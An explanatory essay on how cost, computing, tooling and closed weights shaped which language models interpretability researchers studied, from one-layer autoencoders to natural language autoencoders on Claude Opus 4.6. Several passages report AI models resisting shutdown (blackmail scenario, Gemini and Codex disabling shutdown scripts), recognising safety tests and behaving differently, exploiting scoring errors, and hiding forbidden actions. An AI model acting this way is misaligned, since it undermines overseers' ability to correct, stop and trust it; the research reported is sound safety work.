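Researchers later published features for larger models, and by June 2026 the website Neuronpedia listed features for Olmo 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and several families of Qwen and Gemma models. Llama 3.3 70B, whose features came from Goodfire, is the largest listed model whose name gives its size. It has about 47 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. Someone has trained autoencoders for every listed model, but some features may have no label, and the labels may be untested. For example, Neuronpedia's page for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B showed a label by GPT-4o mini, "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", but no score.

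We would expect this growth if label prices had been holding researchers back, but more open-weight models and autoencoders also became available in the same years. The choice of labeller is more informative. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write labels for models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and EleutherAI had run a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. Researchers could evidently run a larger model than the ones they studied, but to study it they would also have needed autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues had named as their main bottleneck.

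At EleutherAI's lowest price, labelling the 131,072 features of one large autoencoder would cost about $110, whatever the size of the subject model. Cost could still limit someone who wanted a complete set of labels for the largest Llama models, since labelling 500 million features would cost over $400,000.

Labelling neurons avoids the cost of training autoencoders, which Transluce cited as an advantage of its approach. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for neurons scored well below those for autoencoder features. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons can be as compact as those built from features. Their circuit for a verb-agreement task used about 100 neurons. Cammarata also worked with neurons when he examined Kimi K3 that year.

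## Anthropic's models: from a one-layer network to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has the weights of its Claude models and can pay for far more computing than a university group, so lack of access cannot explain which models its interpretability researchers studied. Yet in October 2023 they published a long study of a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Eight months later they moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and by 2026 they were examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

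### How a sparse autoencoder learns

The studies of 2023 and 2024 both used sparse autoencoders, and training one requires no labels. The autoencoder tries to rebuild each of the subject model's activations, x, from a small number of features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, which is never negative, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one:

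loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. Suppose x is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x perfectly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it perfectly, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 0.5. If this pattern is common in the data, training will tend to give it its own feature. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

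A low loss does not guarantee that people can understand an autoencoder's features. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a metric that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory. They relied on several signs instead, including whether the features made sense when they inspected them. By 2024 the team had noticed that autoencoders with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, and it used the loss to choose settings for much larger runs. The loss thus replaced some of the researchers' own inspection, much as the coherence score had for topic models.

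### Why one layer?

Bricken and colleagues trained the one-layer model on 100 billion tokens and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis was of one with 4,096 features.

They gave three reasons for using such a small model. First, it probably has fewer features than a larger one, so a small autoencoder might find all of them, and small autoencoders take little compute to train and are quick to improve. Second, they could train the model for unusually long, which they hoped would make its features cleaner. Third, the model has no later layers, so a feature's effect on the next word is close to a simple sum, and they could calculate it directly.

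The team had first tried to avoid autoencoders by training models that keep few neurons active, in the extreme case only one at a time. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. A small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. This convinced the team that changing the model's design would not produce neurons that each respond to one thing, and that it would have to train an autoencoder as a second network.

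### What one researcher could rate

For the most careful tests, the team chose features that a computer could check without a rater. One feature responds to Arabic script, which is easy to identify because Unicode, the standard list of characters, assigns the script its own blocks. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron whose activations are most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

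Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. A feature for fantasy games, unlike these, has no list of characters to check it against. Whether free labels were available therefore influenced which features received the strictest tests, even though the model was chosen for other reasons.

The team relied on human judgment to measure how interpretable a typical feature was, because they trusted no other measure more. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated features and neurons in a blind test. His rubric covered how confident he was in an explanation, how well the activating texts fitted it, how well the words that the feature made more likely fitted it, and how specific it was. Because top-activating examples alone can mislead, the team divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals, and he scored intervals separately.

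Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn was the only rater and helped write the paper, so the exact scores are weak evidence, but his taste alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The team excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. Jermyn rated about 4% of the 3,636 remaining features and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues say they kept the sample small because rating was labour-intensive. At the pace of Kim and colleagues' experts, Jermyn's ratings would have taken about five or six hours, and rating every interval of every remaining feature would have taken 440 to 610 hours. The real figures are probably higher, because his rubric required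 more thought than their task did.

The team used Claude to evaluate larger numbers of features. Claude wrote a label for each feature from examples, then predicted the feature's activations on 540 tokens of other text. Its predictions were clearly better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the label to judge whether the feature should make a given word more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

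Automated annotation also cost money. The team considered measuring how much of the layer the labels explained by replacing every activation with the one Claude predicted. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, and a proper test would need many texts.

The team said it chose a one-layer model because experiments on it were cheap and fast, which explains the choice better than the cost of annotation does. Rating 162 features and neurons takes about as long in a large model as in a small one, and the team based its automatic labels on a method that Bills and colleagues had already published. Other researchers had also found interpretable features in models with several layers. Researchers did have to look at features after each change to the method, so their time may have helped make experiments slow, but this is an inference.

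### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model by training three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized version of Claude at the time. They studied only the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per token than the neurons do, which reduces the compute needed to train and run autoencoders. Compute requirements thus influenced which part of Sonnet they studied, but not their choice of Sonnet.

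Many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning that they were not active on any token in a sample of ten million:

| Features trained | Share dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest autoencoder had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many that were ever active in the sample. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the number of features found in Sonnet at over 30 million. That figure evidently includes features that were never active in the sample, although some of these may respond to very rare things.

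The features were often more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code, sarcasm or deception. When the researchers strengthened features, Sonnet's answers changed accordingly. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the deception features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

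People inspected only a tiny share of the features. Templeton and colleagues began with four that had straightforward interpretations and studied many more in depth, but even a thousand would be less than 0.01% of the active ones. To check whether a feature's label fitted the text, they had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model than Sonnet, score each example from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They also used automatic methods to rate randomly chosen features and compare them with neurons.

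Here, labelling every feature by hand would have been prohibitively expensive. At the pace and wages of Kim and colleagues' experts, one quick judgement for each of the 11.7 million active features would take 130,000 to 180,000 hours and cost $9 million to $13 million. Writing and scoring labels automatically would cost about $10,000 at EleutherAI's lowest rate. Amodei writes that Anthropic used AI labelling to extend the work from finding features to identifying what they mean.

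Cheap labels did not reduce the computing needed to find the features. The computing needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues measured how the loss fell as they used more computing, and found that any increase should go towards both more features and more steps. They describe their set of features as incomplete. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, about 30 times the number of features in the largest autoencoder. Training an autoencoder with a billion features for the same number of steps would take about 30 times as much computing for a single layer, and the team's results suggest that it would also need more steps.

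### Selected examples and missing baselines

Two weeks before this paper came out, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published predictions about ten things it might do. By his own count, it did three. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) praised the experiments but objected that the paper relied on selected examples and did not compare autoencoders with other methods on any practical task. Strengthening a feature changes what a model writes, but so do further training and several cheaper techniques. He wanted the researchers to list the changes they wanted in advance, then test whether autoencoders made them as well as the alternatives did. He also wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work served the company's reputation more than safety.

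One commenter defended the study by arguing that it mattered a great deal whether the method worked on larger models, and that independent researchers could run many of the missing comparisons but could not run this test. Another pointed out that the team had been clear about how much remained unsolved. Casper accepted this as basically fair, but thought broad statements about "interpretable features for large models" encouraged politicians and investors to believe otherwise. He also conceded that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because an autoencoder needs so much computing before anyone can use it.

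Another commenter read the examples for a feature about dangerous AI and found that some texts plainly about the subject activated it only weakly. If this is common, nobody can set a sensible threshold for an alarm based on the feature.

The objection about baselines was stronger. The ratings of random features partly address the objection about selection, and the commenter was right that few others could have tested a model like Sonnet. But a feature can be labeled accurately and still not help researchers find out what is wrong with a model. Anthropic's own researchers later compared methods on a task of that kind, and autoencoders did poorly.

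### Training a model to describe activations

After a year in which Anthropic also published its attribution graphs, which experts still had to read and group by hand, the company introduced a method that produces sentences instead of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the subject model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only these paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the error:

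loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that text. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is one minus this loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.15, the share is 0.70.

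Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes summaries of what a language model might be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write the summary from the subject model's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually explains 30% to 40% of the variance.
2. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and receives a higher reward the better the reconstructor does. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. This raises the share to between 60% and 80%.

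No one labels activations at either stage. The first stage uses machine-written summaries, which the researchers acknowledge introduce unknown biases. They kept this stage because without it the verbaliser initially produced nonsense, and some early runs drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder has no list of features to label, but each activation a researcher wants to read takes more compute to describe.

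### Results on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6

The team trained a natural language autoencoder for each of the three models and tested the autoencoders on five tasks where it knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the text. Scores on all five tasks improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 score on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder did best on four of the five tasks even though its reconstructions were the least accurate. This does not show that the method works better on larger models, because the three autoencoders received different amounts of training.

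The researchers also tried it on the couplet about a rabbit that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description of Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the difference into a change in Opus's activations. Opus then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affected how Opus completed the couplet, though the edit was unreliable.

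An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model switched, often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data and found that someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The team could check this data without relying on the descriptions, so the fault is good evidence that the descriptions had been a useful guide to the cause.

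They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a safety test as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in the descriptions for 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Opus never mentioned the possibility, and for 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The team could not check directly what the model represented, so they changed things that should affect it. Making the prompts more realistic, for example, lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 tests where they tried it.

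An auditing game provided the comparison that Casper had asked for. The team used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. An AI agent had to discover this hidden objective. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. Both kinds of autoencoder had been trained only on ordinary text.

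The result is useful but leaves the source of the answer unclear. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku, whose training included documents about the scoring errors. Its answer could have come partly from what it learned from those documents, and not only from the activation it was given. This may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to someone who wants to know what one activation contains.

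### The cost of reading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the second stage of training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $1,700, not counting the first stage. They warn that the whole procedure may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models, although they could evidently afford it for Opus 4.6.

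Running the finished system is a more lasting demand on compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts and rule out using the method on every token while a model is training.

To save computation in the tests for awareness, they sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the descriptions showed awareness less often than Opus's written reasoning did. This was partly because the sample could easily miss the revealing passage, which was a small part of an answer several thousand tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such passages often showed no awareness, which more sampling would not fix.

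People now read descriptions to form hypotheses and to check the models that grade those descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. They also graded 22 audit reports to adjust another grader. This grading takes a few days at most, and the number of items to grade does not depend on the size of the subject model.

### Is the fluent text true?

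The descriptions often contain false statements. Some quote sentences that are not in the text, and one description of a passage about Korean history named a source that does not appear in the passage. Broad themes are right more often than details, and statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm anything important by another method.

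To check whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A more basic problem is that the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a false detail is barely penalized if the reconstructor ignores it. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single statement was true.

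Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identifies a further weakness in the reward. Suppose an activation is a single number. According to one description, the number is either −1 or 1, with equal chances. According to another, it is usually 0 but is −2 or 2 a quarter of the time. These descriptions are very different, but they get the same reward because the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1 in both cases. Chen instead trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the descriptions as useful while limiting the growth of unsupported details.

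Studies disagree about that growth. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, while Chen found that unsupported details increased. The studies used different models and measures, so both may be right. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the descriptions improved at every auditing task early in training, but that long training can make them worse at some. Better reconstruction is therefore evidently an imperfect guide to better explanations. Dan Mossing had also worked on the original method, and the pair's changes to it reduced the number of false claims and let the verbaliser use several layers and tokens.

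*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions whether the texts are explanations. A description can contain enough information to pick out one activation among millions without giving the reason for the model's behaviour. Identifying an activation can still be useful. In the Russian case, it told the researchers where to look, but they then had to find the cause in the training data.

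The descriptions are harder to check than the labels of earlier years. A model can check a statement about the prompt by comparing it with the prompt. A statement about what Opus was "considering" cannot be checked this way, and paying a crowdworker or an expert to read it would not settle whether it is true. Someone has to design an experiment to test it, as the team did with the rabbit and the realistic prompts.

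### Priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal of breaking models into parts and explaining how all the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes a shift over the previous year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on watching for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research.

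Lindsey gives two practical reasons. First, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Second, there had been real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why the models had acted this way.

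Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

Lindsey's reasons are usefulness and urgency, and they would hold even if labels were free. The new questions also require far fewer labels, since an investigator needs to understand one incident rather than every part of the model. The expense of a complete account may have made the old goal easier to give up.

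### The limiting cost at each stage

The main constraint on the one-layer work was experimentation, which meant training many autoencoders and having researchers judge the results. Human rating limited the sample to 162 features and neurons, but even with a larger rating budget, the team would not have learned how to train an autoencoder on a bigger model.

The limiting factor for Sonnet was computing. The team moved to this commercial model eight months after the first paper, once it could train large autoencoders. The price of labels had not fallen comparably, since Claude could already write them in 2023. Anyone who wanted labels for millions of features still needed automatic labelling, so cheap annotation made the result more usable but did not prompt the choice of model.

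With Opus 4.6, computing power limits how much of a transcript researchers can read, and expert time limits how many of the resulting claims they can test. A verbaliser that needed less computing power would let them read more, but it would probably worsen the shortage of expert time because it would produce more claims to check.

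## Which models published papers study, and the other reasons for the choice

The studies described so far are well known and may not be typical of the field. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined which models other researchers chose. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research and kept the 184 that studied the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

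In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, although more capable open-weight models had become available. The team also found that in 2019–2020, the median open-weight model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. In 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. This ratio can rise even while researchers move to larger models, as long as the released models grow faster.

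All the papers behind these figures came from one survey, so the figures reflect what its authors thought worth citing. The team recorded only the largest model in each paper, so a detailed study of GPT-2 Small with one brief check on a bigger model counts as a study of the bigger one. The team also excluded papers that studied only closed models, such as Anthropic's work on Claude, and papers that studied only custom models, such as tiny networks trained for one experiment. Including the work on closed models would probably have narrowed the gap, and including the tiny networks would have widened it. Most BERT-style models had no MMLU results, so the team estimated their scores from models of similar size.

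The same paper introduces software for studying large models, which gave its authors a reason to emphasise the gap. But they published their data and code, so others can check the count.

### Counts and complaints since 2024

Only narrower counts seem to exist for 2025 and 2026. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformers, published up to July 2025. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants for 58%. The reviewers attribute this to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. The number of papers peaked in 2022, so these shares mostly describe older work.

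*Modelpedia* (2026) describes a catalogue of 1,026 findings about models. A language model extracted the findings from papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. The Llama, GPT and Mistral families appeared most often. The catalogue covers models' behaviour as well as their internals, and a family name indicates little about a model's size, since Llama models range from about one billion to 405 billion parameters.

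Some papers from these years still use small models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses four models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 8B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, uses models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A few papers can't replace a count, but they suggest that small models were still a normal choice in 2026.

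Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much interpretability research uses small models and simple tasks. For example, many studies examine how a model predicts a single next token, but people use models to write long answers, so the findings may not carry over.

Orgad and colleagues partly blame publishing incentives. Conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a useful application, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". If so, a researcher who has shown that a method works on GPT-2 Small gains little by repeating the work on a model a thousand times larger.

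### How often researchers test explanations on people

If few papers involve paid participants, the participants' wages cannot directly explain most choices of model. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers on explaining models from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and agreed with 88% of its answers in a sample of 25.

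Only 11% of the papers included a user study, while 77% proposed a new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive, but call this explanation anecdotal. User studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which the survey did not cover.

A user study usually tests whether an explanation helps someone, which is different from labelling a neuron, so the 11% figure does not measure how many papers relied on human annotation. It also leaves out the time researchers spent inspecting models themselves. Still, most of these papers had no user study, so paying participants could not have made a larger model more expensive to study. Cost may well have affected whether researchers tested their explanations on people at all.

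### Closed weights

Closed weights are the simplest explanation for why outsiders rarely study frontier models. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers often justify interpretability by the risks of powerful models, but most methods need weights and activations that the developers of those models keep private. Consistent with this, most of the findings in the Modelpedia catalogue that are based on changing something inside a model, or on describing a pattern directly, come from open models.

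Lack of access to closed models can limit even a well-funded team. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team writes that it could not really investigate those models because they were closed.

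But closed weights cannot explain the gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured, because the larger models in their comparison also had open weights.

### Processors and engineers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that computing and engineering explain much of the gap. A model's parameters have to fit into the memory of the processors that run it. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the minimum is easy to calculate:

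| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.2 GB | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 1 |
| Yi-34B | 34 billion | 68 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |

Experiments need additional memory for activations. Above about 70 billion parameters, researchers usually have to split the model across several machines, and their code for reading or changing activations during a calculation then has to work with the split model.

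The team built two systems to remove this burden. NNsight is a programming library, and NDIF is a service that keeps large models running for many researchers to share. An experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that name a part of the model and say what to read or change there.
2. NNsight records these instructions as a graph of operations without running them.
3. NDIF receives the graph and inserts its operations into the model's own calculation.
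4. NDIF runs the model and returns only the values that the researcher asked to keep.

In one example, the researcher sets three neurons in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B to 10. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model then produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The same few lines of code would work on a much larger model without the researcher having to host it.

Memory limits explain why few people study a model with 405 billion parameters, but they are a weaker explanation for the papers whose largest model scored below 40% on MMLU. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention Yi-34B as a smaller but still capable model, and its parameters fit on one 80 GB processor. Many groups have less memory than that, though. The researchers who studied letter counting used one 48 GB graphics card, which could not hold Yi-34B at 16-bit precision but had plenty of room for their largest model.

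Expense can also matter to people who have both the weights and the processors. The DeepMind team considered methods that look inside the model "expensive to apply to frontier models", so it first tried to explain Gemini's behaviour by reading its written reasoning. That worked, and the team did not go on to use the other methods. The team does not say how much of the expense would have come from computing, engineering or interpreting the results.

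### Tools and ready-made autoencoders

Software made some models much easier to study than others. Ordinary machine learning libraries are mainly for training models, while TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda first developed, is for studying how trained models work. Researchers attach small functions called hooks at chosen points in the calculation, and each hook can save, replace or delete the activations there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reports that the library gives detailed access to models such as the GPT-2 family and reduces the need for large computing systems.

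*Pando* (2026), which tests whether interpretability methods can recover the rule behind a model's decisions, gives the clearest account of how tools influenced the choice of model. It used Gemma 2 2B because the model allows fast iteration and works with Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders, and with existing circuit-tracing software. The study trained 720 versions of the model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as the price and colour of a car. Each training run would have been more expensive with a larger model.

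The researchers generated the decision rules themselves, so they knew the correct explanation for every model without paying anyone to find it. Annotation costs therefore cannot explain why they used a model with about two billion parameters.

A rough estimate shows how much work Gemma Scope can save. Each of its larger autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B has two matrices of 3,584 × 131,072 weights, or about 940 million parameters. A set for all 42 layers has about 39 billion, more than four times as many as Gemma itself. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

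6 × (39 × 10⁹ parameters) × (8 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

Anthropic used eight billion tokens for the autoencoders of its one-layer model. Processing that many tokens would take about 1,300 hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would cost about $4,000 at $3 an hour. Saving all the activations first would take about 2.4 petabytes of storage.

The full cost is much higher, because this figure covers only one successful run on efficient code. Developers also have to try different settings, and Google published autoencoders of several sizes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a successor, Gemma Scope 2, which did the same for newer models. A university group that uses these collections avoids paying for the training, but it can study only the models the collections cover.

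At the invented rates used earlier, human labels for this set would cost $6.6 million, over a thousand times the estimated cost of the training run. Automatic labels at EleutherAI's lowest price would cost about $5,000. Annotation would therefore have been the limiting cost for anyone who wanted people to label every feature, but not once a language model could label them instead.

Convenience also matters in the wider field. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen a particular explanation method. The most common reasons were ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%), while only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research support. The question was about methods rather than models, but the same habits would favour a model that already has good software and many earlier papers.

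Tools and annotation partly overlap, since a website that offers labelled features saves its users both computing and labelling. When researchers choose Gemma 2 2B because so many resources exist for it, as Patel and colleagues apparently did for their attribution graphs, earlier spending on labels may be part of the reason. Programmers also write tools for the models that people already study, which leads more people to study those models.

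### The case for starting small

Researchers may also prefer small models because experiments on them take seconds or minutes, so a researcher can quickly repeat one with different settings or discard a bad idea. Despite their complaint, Orgad and colleagues call small-model settings valuable as controlled testbeds.

This defence is strongest if models resemble one another internally. Sawant and Krejčí describe the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it is true, a circuit found in a small model is a good guide to a larger one. Otherwise, researchers might have to start again with every model, in which case Sawant and Krejčí consider the effort to understand language models practically doomed.

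The hypothesis is hard to rely on because "similar" is vague. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no settled account of when a claim about one model's mechanism should hold for another. It proposes several ways mechanisms could correspond, and criteria for which kinds are likely to recur. Some researchers test whether a claim holds for another model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, then runs the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

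GPT-2 Small may not be representative. *MIB* includes it because so many people have studied it, but warns that it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. Small models also cannot do some tasks at all, such as the multiple-choice task that DeepMind studied in Chinchilla.

Small models therefore seem good for developing a method but poor for finding behaviour that only capable models show. Their lower cost is part of their appeal, but the savings come mostly from faster experiments and would remain if all labels were free.

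### DeepMind's argument for newer models

The DeepMind team, led by Nanda, made the best-known case against this preference in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who had moved away from full reverse-engineering, recommend choosing a problem that matters for the safety of future systems, then finding a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in a model that exists today. For example, researchers who want to detect hidden goals in future models could train a goal into a current model and test whether colleagues can discover it.

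Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested or exploit errors in how their work is scored, which earlier models did not do. The team therefore recommends that open-ended exploration use settings that resemble future systems, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception. It leaves out toy models and "tiny language models (e.g. GPT-2 Small)" because researchers could too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. It accepts that projects on small models can be great but wants a stronger justification for them.

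The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to this view. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from this measure about whether autoencoders were useful. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders good for discovering unexpected things, but no longer thinks they justify so much of the field's effort.

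This argument does not involve label prices, and some of the methods the team prefers need very few labels. The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers reduced this recognition using a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

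In the comments, one reader objected that researchers can almost never predict how the most important discoveries will become useful, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. On this view, requiring a practical goal for every project discourages the curiosity behind major advances. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. David Bau, who also worked on NNsight and NDIF, wrote a response called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

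One commenter objected to the choice of models, arguing that methods that work on today's models could fail on future systems, which may know a great deal about their situation and may actively deceive their testers. The commenter expected researchers to learn more from models deliberately trained to have these properties. A co-author of the post agreed that this works for testing one specific property, but doubted that general exploration of an artificial model would reveal much about real ones. The commenter largely accepted this.

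One reader in effect defended small models by arguing that people should look for lost keys under the lamp post first, because if the keys are there, they will find them sooner. The argument is sound if researchers eventually look elsewhere, but the DeepMind team worries that many do not.

The advice is also easier to follow inside a large company. The team acknowledges having access to frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power, and says it mostly left these advantages out of its argument. It adds that simple methods suit outsiders because they need less computing power. The lower computing requirement helps outsiders only with open-weight models.

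### Separating annotation cost from the other causes

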